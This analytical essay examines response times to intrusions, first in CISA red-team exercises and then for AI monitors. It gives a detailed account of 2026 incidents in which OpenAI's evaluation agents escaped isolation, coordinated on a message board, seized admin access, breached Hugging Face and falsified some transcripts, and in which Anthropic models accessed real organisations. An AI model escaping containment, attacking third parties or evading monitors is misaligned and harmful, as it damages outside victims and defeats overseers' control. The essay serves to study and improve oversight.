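A red team, unlike accident investigators, knows when each of its simulated attacks started and how many it made, so it can time the defenders' responses and count the attacks that nobody noticed. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) tests government bodies and infrastructure operators this way and has published several of the results. The intruders in these tests are people, but the defenders, like staff who watch AI agents, have to notice a few harmful actions among many ordinary ones and stop them.

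### Months inside a network

In 2022, CISA's testers spent three months attacking a large infrastructure operator at its request. CISA considered the operator's security mature, but the operator's staff did not detect the testers. In the second phase, the testers tried to get caught by staging 13 events that should have provoked a response. The operator did not react to seven of the first eight, including the transfer of a gigabyte of mock sensitive data to an outside computer. In the one exception, it isolated the affected machine and sent it for examination, so CISA's overall verdict that the operator detected nothing is slightly too harsh.

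The Record's *CISA red-teamed a 'large critical infrastructure organization' and didn't get caught* (2023) reports that the testers had only moderate success. An additional login check kept them out of one sensitive system without anyone having to notice them.

In an unannounced 2023 test of a US federal agency, testers imitated a foreign government's hackers for five months before telling the agency's security team that they were there. According to CISA (2024), nobody on the team appeared to be investigating them at that point.

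The agency's defenses had picked up several traces of the intrusion. Security software had caught some of the testers' tools, but staff did not always read its alerts each day. System administrators had spent weeks investigating strange network behavior without the security team knowing. The security team also did not monitor one kind of outgoing traffic, because it believed the agency's parent organization did. Better detection software would not have fixed most of this, because the warnings existed but did not reach anyone who would act on them.

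Five months is a minimum, because the intrusion went undetected until CISA announced itself. Real intruders are usually discovered sooner. In the cases that Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, investigated in 2024, intruders stayed undetected for a median of 11 days. Mandiant sells help with break-ins, so it benefits when companies worry about slow detection, but its figure may well be too low because it leaves out undiscovered intrusions. It also includes attackers who announce themselves, as ransomware gangs do when they demand payment. The median in those cases was five days, compared with 26 days when another outside party raised the alarm.

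### Alerts that nobody acted on

CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* describes a three-month test of another infrastructure operator and gives more detail on what happened when the testers tried to attract attention. The table shows some of the events they staged.

| Staged event | Response |
|---|---|
| 1 GB of mock sensitive data sent outside | First attempt probably blocked; second succeeded, and the operator cut off the machine hours later |
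| Known malicious file placed on a central server | Security software removed it |
| Central server connected to an outside computer | None identified |
| Several administrators' accounts locked | Accounts reopened within minutes, probably automatically; no sign that anyone responded |
| New high-level administrator account created | None, because the alert for this was switched off |
| Simulated ransomware on users' computers | Two of nine users reported it; staff then found every affected computer |

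The software removed the malicious file as intended, but CISA thought that finding such a file on a central server should have prompted an urgent investigation. An automatic block can make an incident look finished while the intruder is still inside the network. Earlier in the test, the operator's software had stopped another malicious file and raised an alert, but staff did not read or respond to it.

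Most users who saw the simulated ransomware dealt with it themselves. Five probably restarted their computers, one kept closing the program and went on working, and another took two hours to remove it. The two reports were enough because the attack hit several people at once. If each of the nine users independently had a two-in-nine chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 1 − (7/9)⁹, or about 90%. With only one affected user, it would be 22%. An organization that relies on employees to report a misbehaving AI agent has the same problem when only one employee can see what the agent is doing.

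CISA also concluded that the operator's managers had misjudged how likely an attack was and how much damage it could do. The security team had warned them about outdated software, and they had accepted the risk. The operator later installed a firewall to compensate, but staff set it to watch traffic without blocking any. Someone reading a list of the operator's defenses would have counted that firewall as protection.

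In August 2026, CISA published the results of two red-team tests. Starks (2026), in *Water sector passes, government sector fails*, reports that a water organization quarantined three compromised workstations in 2, 10 and 20 minutes. At a government organization, security staff did not respond to the low- and medium-severity alerts they received. Thousands of false positives, some rated more severe, had obscured the real alerts.

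The water organization's response times are good but vary tenfold within a single test. If each intrusion had needed 15 minutes to cause serious harm, the organization would have stopped two of the three. Starks doesn't make clear whether the times were measured from when the intruder got in or from when the alert appeared, so the full response times may have been longer.

Calling the water organization's result a pass is also generous. *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs* (Paganini, 2026) quotes CISA's conclusion that the testers took full control of both networks. At the water organization, they did so only after insiders gave them the access they would have had if nobody had caught them. The defenders then detected them again on a system deeper in the network and isolated that system too. But neither organization had a process for canceling stolen login tokens,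 which keep a user signed in, so disconnecting a computer might have left an intruder with working access elsewhere.

CISA's published results do not include how fast the defenders expected to be, so they can't show that anyone overestimated their speed. They are better evidence of mistaken beliefs about coverage. The federal agency thought somebody else was watching its traffic, and the infrastructure operator did not know that one of its alerts was off. Asking the security team to write down its expected detection time before the test begins would take almost no effort and would allow a comparison with the actual time.

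### Whether red teams are too good

Five months may not be a typical time to detection, because CISA's testers are professionals who imitate foreign intelligence services, and most of the trouble an organization faces will probably be clumsier. CISA's advisories are also not a random sample. Organizations requested most of these tests, and the agency publishes few of the results, so nobody can use them to work out how often defenders fail.

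The testers' skill doesn't explain how defenders handled the staged events, though, because the testers were trying to be noticed. At the federal agency, too, the testers tried to draw the defenders' attention after meeting their first goals, by imitating a wider and often less sophisticated set of attackers. The security team still did not appear to be investigating when CISA introduced itself.

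ABC News reported in June 2015 that undercover testers from the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general had carried mock explosives or banned weapons past airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. The inspector general, John Roth, later told Congress that the testers were auditors without any special knowledge or training. They may have been calmer than real smugglers, since they did not risk prison. The test also measured only detection, at a checkpoint where screeners were working and looking for such items.

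Red teams may also have help that a real attacker would lack. CISA's testers began their test of the infrastructure operator without knowing what technology it used, but insiders later gave them a list of targets. The defenders cut off much of the testers' access over several weeks, after which the two sides agreed that the defenders would stop intervening and only report what they saw. The testers' progress after that point is not evidence that the defenders were slow.

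The defenders also had some help. The operator's staff began looking for intruders only after CISA told them about the weakness its testers had used, which a real attacker would have kept secret. They then took a week to declare an incident. The federal agency got a warning about an unpatched server but took more than two weeks to install the available fix. CISA found that an unknown third party had exploited the same flaw, so the government red team was not the only group able to get in.

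The tests also spared defenders some of the hardest decisions. At the infrastructure operator, fully stopping the intruders would have meant shutting down a critical server and interrupting hundreds of systems. CISA notes that a real attack would have forced the operator to do this. Nobody had to make that choice during the exercise, so the test didn't measure how long the managers would have hesitated.

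The value of a stress test as evidence depends on what the organization wants to claim. To estimate how long ordinary faults last, it needs a broad sample of them, which a red team can't provide. In a control argument, the organization assumes that the AI is trying to cause harm, so it needs to test against a capable adversary, and an average over clumsy attacks would be misleading.

A red team can also be too familiar to the defenders it tests. The federal agency's defenders were used to catching internal testers who worked in particular ways, and CISA's team, which worked differently, got past nearly all of their detection rules. Years of passing its own tests could easily have persuaded the agency that its detection was good.

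### Synthetic attacks on AI monitors

AI companies test their monitors with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts written or generated to contain the kind of harmful actions a misaligned AI might take. The company runs the monitor on these transcripts and counts how many are flagged. This is much cheaper than sending people into a network for three months, and a company can repeat it whenever it changes the monitor. But it tests only the software, whereas CISA's tests also involved the people who were supposed to read the alerts.

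A flag stops an agent only if people act on it, and a second filter may discard the flag before they see it, as often happens at Anthropic. GovAI criticizes Anthropic for reporting how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks but not how many of those attacks reach a human reviewer. The filter may discard mostly false alarms and keep nearly all the attacks, but the published figures don't show that.

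GovAI recommends that companies report four measurements:

- the share of model outputs they monitor, for each type of deployment
- the share of synthetic attacks that the monitoring system sends to human review
- the share of those attacks that reviewers escalate
- the time between an attack and its detection

It also recommends that companies make their synthetic attacks resemble the real attacks they fear, because otherwise the two middle figures would mean little.

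The first three figures can be multiplied. Suppose a company monitors 95% of its agents' activity, its system sends 80% of synthetic attacks to a person, and reviewers escalate 75% of the ones they see. If real attacks are as likely in unmonitored activity as anywhere else, and as easy to spot as the synthetic ones, the share that leads to an escalation is

0.95 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.57.

Together, the three figures mean that 43% of attacks would continue without anyone raising the alarm, though none of them looks worrying by itself. A company that published only the first figure would seem to monitor almost everything.

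The share that reviewers escalate is probably the hardest of these to measure accurately, because reviewers who know they are reading test material will look for the attack. A company would learn more by planting synthetic attacks in the ordinary review queue without telling the reviewers.

The same method would give a realistic figure for the delay before detection. Running a monitor on stored transcripts shows whether it catches an attack, but not how long the monitor would take to start reading during a real one, or how long a person would take to open the alert. Even an accurate measurement of this delay ends at detection, so it leaves out the rest of the response time.

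The realism of the test attacks can matter more than anything else about the test. In *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators*, Griffin, Makins and colleagues (2026) found that the measured miss rate of a monitor OpenAI had formerly used ranged from under 1% to 23%, depending on how they produced the test attacks. A company could therefore publish an excellent detection rate in good faith while greatly overestimating its monitor. CISA's testers may be more skilled than most intruders, but a synthetic attack can just as easily be less sophisticated than one by the AI it is meant to represent.

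### What OpenAI had published about its coding agents

In March 2026, OpenAI described how it monitored the coding agents its employees use. AiNews' *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks* summarizes the results. Over about five months, the monitor read tens of millions of agent sessions and rated the severity of each within 30 minutes after it ended. No session received the highest rating, and about 1,000 drew moderate-severity alerts, many because OpenAI's own testers had provoked the behavior.

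OpenAI's monitor raised a thousand alerts in five months, or about seven a day, which is few enough for people to read properly. The government organization in CISA's 2026 test had too many to read properly. But a low alert count is reassuring only if the monitor misses little, and OpenAI acknowledged that it could not yet say with confidence how much harmful behavior the monitor missed in real traffic.

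OpenAI offered one comparison with human judgment. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, along with others. GovAI objects that this is weak evidence if employees notice only the obvious cases. A perfect record on a handful of reports would also prove little, because a monitor that misses a quarter of the cases employees report would still flag ten out of ten about 6% of the time (0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.06).

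The monitor also got a perfect score on a test in which an agent tried to sabotage OpenAI's code covertly. OpenAI called the test unrealistically straightforward in many ways and planned harder ones. It warned that the monitor depends on reading an agent's reasoning, so detection could get worse if future models reveal less of it. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

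OpenAI reported that less than 0.1% of traffic from these coding agents was unmonitored, mostly from custom or local setups. That figure did not cover the models in the hacking tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says those models ran without the automatic review it uses in production and concludes that its production guardrails would have detected the activity as unsafe.

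OpenAI may not have been misled by its own 99.9% figure for coding agents. It had switched off some safeguards so that the tests would show everything the models could do, and it mistakenly trusted an isolated test environment to contain them. Outsiders had less information and could easily take the figure to cover the whole company. If OpenAI had reported coverage separately for each type of deployment, as GovAI recommends, outsiders could have seen before the break-in that the tests were unmonitored.

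## How long AI companies took to notice and stop their own agents in 2026

No monitor was reading the agents' reasoning during the hacking tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in, but OpenAI's employees and security software had noticed signs of trouble weeks earlier. The company later published a table of events timed to the minute, which shows how long most steps in its response took. Anthropic found similar incidents of its own three days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, and they were already months old.

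### Three warnings before the break-in

In May 2026, OpenAI was training research models that it did not plan to release. It intended many of the agents in these training runs to work alone and without internet access. On May 12, one agent left a note for others in a shared internal service that supplied their software, and such notes gradually became a message board. On May 26, agents used the same service to reach the internet. OpenAI says an internal team noticed some of this activity at about that time, but does not say what the team did about it.

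The second warning came on June 27, when security software detected scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to a hacking evaluation and found that its agents were using the shared service as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff then advised that nobody needed to stop the run.

Detection and acknowledgement had worked, and the response ended at the decision stage. But the diagnosis was incomplete, because responders did not discover until July that agents had gained administrator control of the service the day before the alert.

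OpenAI gives no reason for the June 27 decision. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026) that the company's report contains essentially none of its employees' reasoning. This makes it hard to know what would have helped. The staff may have thought that scanning was normal in a hacking test, in which case they needed a better description of what an escape looks like. Or they may have seen the danger but been reluctant to interrupt the run, in which case they needed a clearer rule about when to stop.

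The third warning was an outage late on July 4, when the agents sent the shared service so many requests that it stopped working. Responders opened a security incident the next day, found the agents' administrator access and took the service offline, eight days after the June alert. If the agents had made fewer requests, they might have kept their access for longer.

OpenAI had a rebuilt service running by 1:16 a.m. UTC on July 6, less than six hours after opening the incident. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company believed it had fixed the problem. Three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed that day, which gave some support to that belief. Hacking evaluations resumed on July 7, and agents were back on the internet by another route at 12:06 a.m. on July 8.

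The leaders of the July 5 response did not know about the message board, or at least did not grasp its importance. Yet the responders to the June alert had identified it, and another team had seen it in May. As at the federal agency CISA tested in 2023, one group's findings did not reach the people who needed them.

Stopping the run on June 27 might not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. The agents that attacked it came from evaluations that started on July 7 or later, and even taking the whole service offline kept agents off the internet for only a few days. But stopping the run earlier would have given OpenAI another week to find the administrator access and ask why separate agents were talking to each other.

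### From July 8 to the stop

The agents organized themselves much faster than OpenAI responded. Two employees of METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, examined the episode with a colleague from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that more than 50 agents joined the main message board within a few hours of its first message on July 8. Roughly 1,200 had used it by July 13, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

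The first Hugging Face secrets leaked at 4:38 a.m. on July 11, just over three days after the agents regained internet access. Later that day, the agents ran their first command on one of Hugging Face's machines. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling part of one machine to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines.

Hugging Face noticed the attack far sooner than OpenAI did. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. Since the attack lasted from July 11 to 13, Hugging Face probably detected it on the first day. Its staff's response may not be the only reason the attack ended, because many of the agents' runs stopped early on July 12 for reasons METR could not determine.

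On July 16, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent system had hacked it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected its own data. By then, six days had passed since the first secrets leaked, and OpenAI apparently did not know that its own agents were responsible.

OpenAI's security software raised another alert on July 19, this time about unusual activity involving the shared service's accounts. The table shows what happened next, with times in UTC.

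| Time | Event | Time since the alert |
|---|---|---|
| 12:03 p.m. | Security software raises the alert | 0:00 |
| 2:43 p.m. | Agents read 956 stored secrets | 2:40 |
| 3:59 p.m. | Agents gain full control of an underlying machine | 3:56 |
| 4:48 p.m. | An agent creates an administrator account | 4:45 |
| 5:37 p.m. | Responders begin stopping the evaluation runs | 5:34 |
| 12:55 a.m. (July 20) | Responders delete the administrator account | 12:52 |

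Much of the damage to OpenAI's own systems therefore happened after the alert. The 956 secrets included login details for the security software that raised the alert, so a longer delay might have let the agents interfere with the monitoring.

OpenAI does not break down the five and a half hours, so most of that time could have been spent waiting for someone to respond or investigating. July 19 was a Sunday, and the alert came at 5:03 a.m. in San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters. The two earlier alerts also came on weekends, one of them Independence Day weekend. Three alerts are too few to show that weekends slowed the response, and some of the responders may have been in other time zones. But an announced drill on a weekday morning would not have tested how fast people respond on a weekend or at 5 a.m.

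OpenAI still had more to shut down after it stopped the first runs. It finished blocking new launches of the evaluation on July 20, and by July 23 staff had reported the whole family of research models shut down. On July 25, the company stopped all training and use of the main model involved. On July 29, six days after the reported shutdown, it found and shut down one more saved version of a model from the same family.

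OpenAI says that last version had little traffic and reports no harm from it, but the company had announced the shutdown internally before it was complete. To confirm that they have stopped every copy of a model, staff need a reliable list of where the copies are running. OpenAI has since begun building company-wide tools to find and halt evaluations, which suggests that its responders had no quick way to do so in July.

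### Where OpenAI lost the time

OpenAI went through the response chain twice, first from May to July and again after the agents regained internet access. The next table shows the step at which each delay occurred.

| Interval | Length | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Staff notice unapproved activity (about May 26) to the first security alert (June 27) | About 32 days | Acknowledgement or diagnosis |
| First alert to the service going offline (July 5) | 8 days | Decision |
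| Rebuilt service online (July 6) to agents back on the internet (July 8) | 47 hours | Verification |
| Agents back on the internet to the next alert (July 19) | 11.5 days | Detection |
| That alert to the first attempt to stop the runs | 5 hours 34 minutes | Acknowledgement, diagnosis and decision |
| That alert to the link with Hugging Face (July 20) | About a day | Diagnosis |
| First attempt to stop the runs to the model family's reported shutdown (July 23) | About 4 days | Shutdown |
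| Reported shutdown to the end of the last known version (July 29) | 6 days | Verification |

Assigning the delays takes some judgment. The team that noticed the activity in May might have told nobody, or might have reported it to people who did not see why it mattered. The diagnosis on July 20 overlapped with the shutdown, because responders kept investigating after they began stopping the runs.

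The longest delay came after people had noticed the problem. About 40 days passed between the sighting in May and the service going offline. In July, nobody at OpenAI appears to have noticed anything for 11.5 days. Better detection software would have shortened the July delay but not the one that began in May.

The total response time depends on which act counts as the start of the harm. CNA's *Exclusive-OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* (2026), a Reuters story, cites researchers who say OpenAI's agents hijacked Hugging Face users' accounts and probed the site as early as May. OpenAI's report dates the first use of an exposed Hugging Face login to May 13. However, the company says it has no evidence linking its agents' May 26 activity on the site to the July breach.

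| Start of the clock | Time until OpenAI began stopping runs on July 19 |
|---|---|
| An agent uses an exposed Hugging Face login (May 13) | 67 days |
| Agents reach the internet through the shared service (May 26) | 54 days |
| Agents regain internet access (July 8) | 11.7 days |
| Hugging Face's secrets leak (July 11) | 8.5 days |
| Security alert (July 19) | 5.6 hours |

A company that timed itself from the alert could accurately say that it had responded in under six hours. But OpenAI was 8.5 days too late for Hugging Face whichever starting point is used, because an earlier start adds equally to the time it had and the time it took. OpenAI had a little over three days and took almost 12 if the count starts on July 8, and it had 45 days and took 54 if the count starts on May 26.

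OpenAI took the shared service offline on July 5, just over five days before the first secrets leaked. If the repair had kept the agents off the internet, that response would have been fast enough to protect Hugging Face, despite the wasted weeks before it.

### Who discovered the July activity

Reuters and OpenAI give different accounts of the discovery. In its first public statement, on July 21, OpenAI wrote that its security team had discovered the unusual activity internally. In its August technical report, OpenAI credited the July 19 alert.

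Reuters reported in July that OpenAI did not realize its agent was responsible for the Hugging Face breach until after Hugging Face's announcement. CTech's *OpenAI took days to realize its own AI agent breached Hugging Face*, which relays the Reuters story, adds that staff spotted clues in internal logs over the weekend of July 18 and 19. Reuters could not establish what prompted them to look. OpenAI said the reporting contained "several inaccuracies" but declined to identify them.

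Both accounts could be largely true. An alert unrelated to Hugging Face's announcement may have led staff to look at the logs. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), which the programmer Simon Willison based on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference, OpenAI asked Hugging Face on July 20 to cancel some login details that its investigators had found. Hugging Face replied that it had already canceled them, which made OpenAI realize that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

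But if the announcement prompted the search, OpenAI's own detection was weaker than the July 19 alert suggests. If no victim had investigated and gone public, the agents might have continued longer.

Even by OpenAI's account, its software did not detect the attack on Hugging Face. The July 19 alert concerned separate activity against OpenAI's own systems, which the company says played no part in the break-in. If the agents had left those systems alone after July 13, there would have been no alert that day, and OpenAI might have had to learn about the break-in from Hugging Face.

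Three people told Reuters that an agent had earlier left notes explaining how agents could free themselves from OpenAI's internal restrictions, and one said that monitoring systems had been disconnected during earlier tests. Reuters could not link these events to the July break-in. Four people familiar with OpenAI's testing said that the company often runs several evaluations at once, which makes it hard for employees to watch them all in real time.

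### Whether OpenAI's current monitor would have helped

OpenAI says that if the monitor it had deployed by August had been running in July, it would have detected the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

The claim is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about their actions. Some described the attack in their reasoning as unauthorized or unethical, so a monitor reading it would have found plenty to flag. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, but OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors see. METR describes the falsification as small in scale, so it probably could not have hidden an attack that hundreds of agents discussed for days.

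However, OpenAI revised and expanded its monitoring after it knew what these agents had done. It improved its monitor's ability to catch the kinds of behavior seen in the incident so that it could review old training and evaluation runs, but it does not say whether the deployed monitor is the same one. Success on the July transcripts is good evidence that the monitor would catch a repeat of the incident, but much weaker evidence that it would catch an attack that looks different.

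A fairer test would use incidents the monitor wasn't developed on, perhaps from another company, and would also count false alerts. OpenAI gives no false-alert rate for this result. According to METR, OpenAI's July experiments launched tens of thousands of agents. If there were 30,000 agents and the monitor wrongly paged staff about one in every 1,000 of them, staff would have received about 30 false pages along with the real one.

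OpenAI claims that the monitor would have paged its staff, but not that the staff would have prevented the breach. On July 19, responders took five and a half hours to begin stopping the runs, so a day's notice would have been enough time to begin. But they did not finish blocking new launches until July 20, so a day might have been barely enough to stop every agent that could join the attack.

The June 27 alert is a closer precedent than the July 19 alert. It also concerned agents in a hacking evaluation that were using the shared service as a message board, and staff investigated and let the run continue. A day's notice doesn't help if the staff who receive the alert decide that nothing needs to be stopped.

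Staff might have made a better decision in July than in June, because they had just dealt with a serious compromise of the same service and because an alert quoting an agent's plan to attack another company would be harder to dismiss than one about network scanning. OpenAI has also since told responders to pause severe cases they can't quickly clear. But the new monitor and the new rule address different failures, and the claim about an earlier page is evidence only for the monitor.

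### Anthropic's late discoveries

In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta both said that their models had also hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* adds that three of Anthropic's Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real organizations during misconfigured evaluations.

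Anthropic's incidents dated from April, but the company did not find them until July 24, in a review prompted by OpenAI's disclosure three days earlier. They had gone unnoticed for 12 to 16 weeks, longer than any single delay in OpenAI's timeline. The delay also seems to have had a simpler cause, which is that nobody had looked for the evidence. It was probably not hard to read, since Anthropic found the incidents within three days of OpenAI's announcement.

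Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on the day the review began, without waiting for the results. OpenAI's on-call staff had made the opposite choice in June. Anthropic's decision was easier because it already knew what had happened at OpenAI and because pausing internal tests doesn't interrupt a service that customers use. But the April incidents were long past by the time Anthropic paused its tests, so the pause could only prevent new ones.

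In one of Anthropic's cases, an outside organization responded much sooner than the company did. A harmful package reached PyPI, a public library from which programmers download Python code. PyPI's automatic checks removed it in about an hour, much faster than any human response in these cases, but by then it had already run on 15 systems. Only a check before publication would have dependably protected the first people who downloaded it.

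In August, Anthropic found another case, which the July review had missed. It dated from January, so it had gone unnoticed for at least six months. A company that searches its records and finds several incidents may still have missed others, even though it may reasonably feel that it now knows the extent of the problem.

The dates of an incident can also show how long a company or government took to hear about it, which is different from how long the AI company took to detect it. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and the Australian government learned of it only in September. These dates don't separate the time OpenAI took to notice the breach from the time it took to report it. Either way, the government could not investigate its own system until it knew. When OpenAI found the stolen login details in the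 Hugging Face incident, by contrast, it contacted the company the same day.

### Missing incidents and company timelines

These cases can't be used to estimate a typical response time. They leave out incidents that nobody has discovered yet, and Anthropic's January case went undiscovered until August. They probably also leave out incidents that a company stopped within minutes and never announced. There is no way to tell which omission matters more.

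OpenAI had also deliberately weakened some safeguards for its hacking evaluations. The UK AI Security Institute turned off cyber safeguards for a July 2026 test in which an Anthropic model submitted malicious code to a real software project. Delays in noticing and stopping agents may be much longer in such tests than under constant monitoring. But reduced safeguards are a reason to watch a test more closely, and OpenAI was watching these agents less closely than its ordinary coding agents.

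Most of the dates come from the companies. OpenAI invited outside reviewers but limited their review to June 26 through July 13, and nearly all the transcripts they read dated from July 7 or later. The sighting in May and the alert on July 19 fell outside that period. METR's team also did not examine how OpenAI had investigated the incident, and did not see OpenAI's report before publication. No outsider has therefore checked the intervals that matter most for response time, except those that Hugging Face or the press can confirm.

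OpenAI's wording is also inconsistent. In its technical report, OpenAI wrote that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response," but in its blog post of the same day it wrote "should have," which admits a mistake rather than only describing what was possible.

Few of these cases include a forecast to compare with the actual response time. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published a pre-incident estimate of how quickly it would notice and stop an agent that escaped from a test, so the delays aren't evidence that either company expected to be faster.

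OpenAI restarted its evaluations on July 7 because it thought it had fixed the shared service, but agents were on the internet again within about a day. This is the clearest mistaken belief in the record, and it was about whether a stop had worked rather than how long stopping would take.

Two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives about poor monitoring of new models during testing, according to a New York Times report quoted in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (2026) by Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry. The executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. If that account is right, the executives had been told about the gap. They may have judged that the danger was small, or accepted it to keep to the schedule. A more accurate estimate of response time would have changed their decision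 only if they had been willing to delay the tests.

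## Calculating the chance that people act in time

If an organization's staff usually need 30 minutes to stop an AI agent and the harm takes an hour, a realistic estimate also has to include how often they will need more than an hour. Nuclear engineers have a similar problem, because power plant workers sometimes have to finish a job before a fire or a leak disables the reactor's cooling. The engineers use human reliability analysis, a set of methods for estimating how often people fail at a safety task, including by being too slow.

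### Feasible and reliable actions

In 1975, a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant damaged the cables for both the main and the backup equipment used to shut the plant down safely. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) later required plants to separate such cables with fire barriers, or to space them apart and install fire detectors and automatic sprinklers. In the early 1990s, a widely used barrier material was found to resist fire for less time than the rules required. Some plants compensated by relying on workers to operate valves and switches by hand during a fire. They did this without asking the NRC for approval, and in 2002 the agency told the industry that these plants were breaking the rules.

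AI companies make a similar substitution when they let an agent act without a prior check and count on staff to catch any harm afterwards. The NRC was willing to consider exemptions, and in 2007 it published *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* to help its reviewers judge them. An action is feasible if people can complete it in the time available. It is reliable if different crews can do so under varying conditions with a high rate of success. A crew that succeeds in one attempt out of three has shown that the action is feasible, but not that it is reliable.

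One successful shutdown drill shows only that a shutdown is feasible. To judge reliability, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) wants nuclear plants to allow for what a demonstration leaves out. A door may be locked, a valve may be stiff or a radio may not work. Fire hoses may block the corridor, and the worker may be at the other end of the plant when the alarm sounds. Crews can only talk through some steps, because performing them would disturb a running reactor. A company has the same problem if it can't cut off its working AI agents for a drill.

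### The margin for a real emergency

In 2004, after looking for measurements and finding none it could use, the NRC asked six experts how much time to add to the time a job took in a demonstration. The experts included inspectors, former plant staff, a psychologist and a fire risk specialist. They worked through four hypothetical fires, each with an assumed demonstration time, and estimated how long the same job would take in a real emergency.

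| Task | Demonstration | Estimate for a real fire, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Pull fuses so that relief valves stay shut | 9 minutes | 2.0 to 3.0 |
| Notice that relief valves have opened, then pull the fuses | 4.5 minutes | 2.1 to 6.6 |
| Switch cooling water to protected equipment | 24 minutes | 1.2 to 1.9 |
| Do the same after the fire has closed three valves | 32 minutes | 1.3 to 1.9 |

The experts agreed on a margin of at least a factor of two, so a job that takes 30 minutes in a demonstration should have at least 60 minutes available. They thought the extra time would cover the shortcomings of a demonstration and the differences between people, and leave some time to correct a mistake. The NRC presents this margin as an illustration and does not insist on it in every case.

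The margin is the experts' judgment rather than a measurement. For the first task, they initially wanted to add between one and 30 minutes. After explaining their reasons to each other, they wanted to add between nine and 18. Some of them had probably learned of delays they had overlooked, but panels can also converge because one member dominates, as the NRC acknowledges. The experts had no time to revise their estimates for the second task, which may be one reason those estimates vary so much.

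The factor of two is meant to be applied to a demonstrated time rather than an estimate. The NRC mentions an extreme case in which a complex job, expected to take 30 minutes, took nearly 90 in a fairly realistic demonstration. Doubling the estimate would have given 60 minutes, less than the demonstration took, while doubling the demonstrated time gives nearly 180. A company that has estimated its shutdown time but never run a drill needs to allow for both the difference between its estimate and a drill and the difference between a drill and a real shutdown.

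An association of companies that operate boiling-water reactors objected to the NRC's approach, calling many of the requirements "theoretical." It argued that plants already assumed unusually severe fires when they calculated the time available, so extra allowances for slow staff made an already cautious estimate even more cautious. It also doubted that anyone could determine all the possible delays to an action. The NRC replied that the uncertainties "genuinely exist" and that people are typically less reliable than a fire barrier.

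A severe fire and a stiff valve are separate problems, and allowing for one doesn't cover the other. But a plant that has rehearsed in breathing masks, with its workers starting from the far side of the site, has already included some of the delays that the extra time is meant to cover. The NRC accepted this, and asks for less extra time when the demonstration is more realistic. By the same reasoning, an AI company needs to add more time after a scheduled drill on a weekday morning than after a surprise drill at night.

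Comparing a doubled time with a limit gives only a yes or a no. A company whose margin is 1.9 fails and one whose margin is 2.0 passes, although the risk is nearly the same. The NRC concedes that this kind of test may not work when time is short and the job is complicated. Many AI incidents are like that, and a probability is more useful for them.

### Being too slow and being wrong

The NRC's *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*, published in 2022, separates two ways in which people can fail. They may do everything correctly but finish too late, or they may have enough time and get something wrong. The overall chance of failure is

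P = 1 − (1 − Pt)(1 − Pc)

where Pt is the chance that the time people require exceeds the time available, and Pc is the chance that they make a mistake that defeats the response. If Pt is 5% and Pc is 4%, people fail about 8.8% of the time.

The mistakes that make up Pc can occur in detection, understanding, decision-making, carrying out the action, or coordination between teams. These correspond closely to the steps by which a company stops an AI agent. To estimate the chance of each mistake, an analyst starts from a base rate, which depends on how familiar the situation is, how good the information is and how complex the task is. The analyst then adjusts it for conditions such as poor staffing or distraction. Suppose the base rate is 1%, one condition doubles the error rate and another triples it. The NRC adds the increases together instead of multiplying them:

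1% × (1 + (2 − 1) + (3 − 1)) = 4%.

An analyst may lower the estimated chance of failure if people have a good chance of noticing their mistake and correcting it. The NRC urges restraint in doing so, because its base rates already assume that colleagues check each other's work, and because no second chance is truly independent of the first. For example, an engineer who misreads an alert will probably misread it again unless new information appears.

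Calculating Pt and Pc separately prevents a company from fixing the wrong problem. In June 2026, OpenAI's staff investigated an alert about their agents and advised that nobody needed to stop the run. Their mistake falls under Pc, and a faster shutdown tool would not have prevented it.

It is harder to separate slow responses from wrong decisions when people make a mistake and recover. An engineer might dismiss an alert, reconsider an hour later and then stop the agent. According to *IDHEAS Suite for Human Reliability Analysis* (Chang, 2024), the time required should cover only responses without such mistakes, but the measurements the NRC has used also include responses with them. A company can count the engineer's lost hour as a slow response or a wrong decision, but it should not count it as both.

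Companies also have to measure the time available and the time required from the same moment. The NRC measures both from when operators receive a cue, such as an alarm. A company that instead measures the time available from the agent's first harmful act has to measure the time required from that act too.

### How widely response times vary

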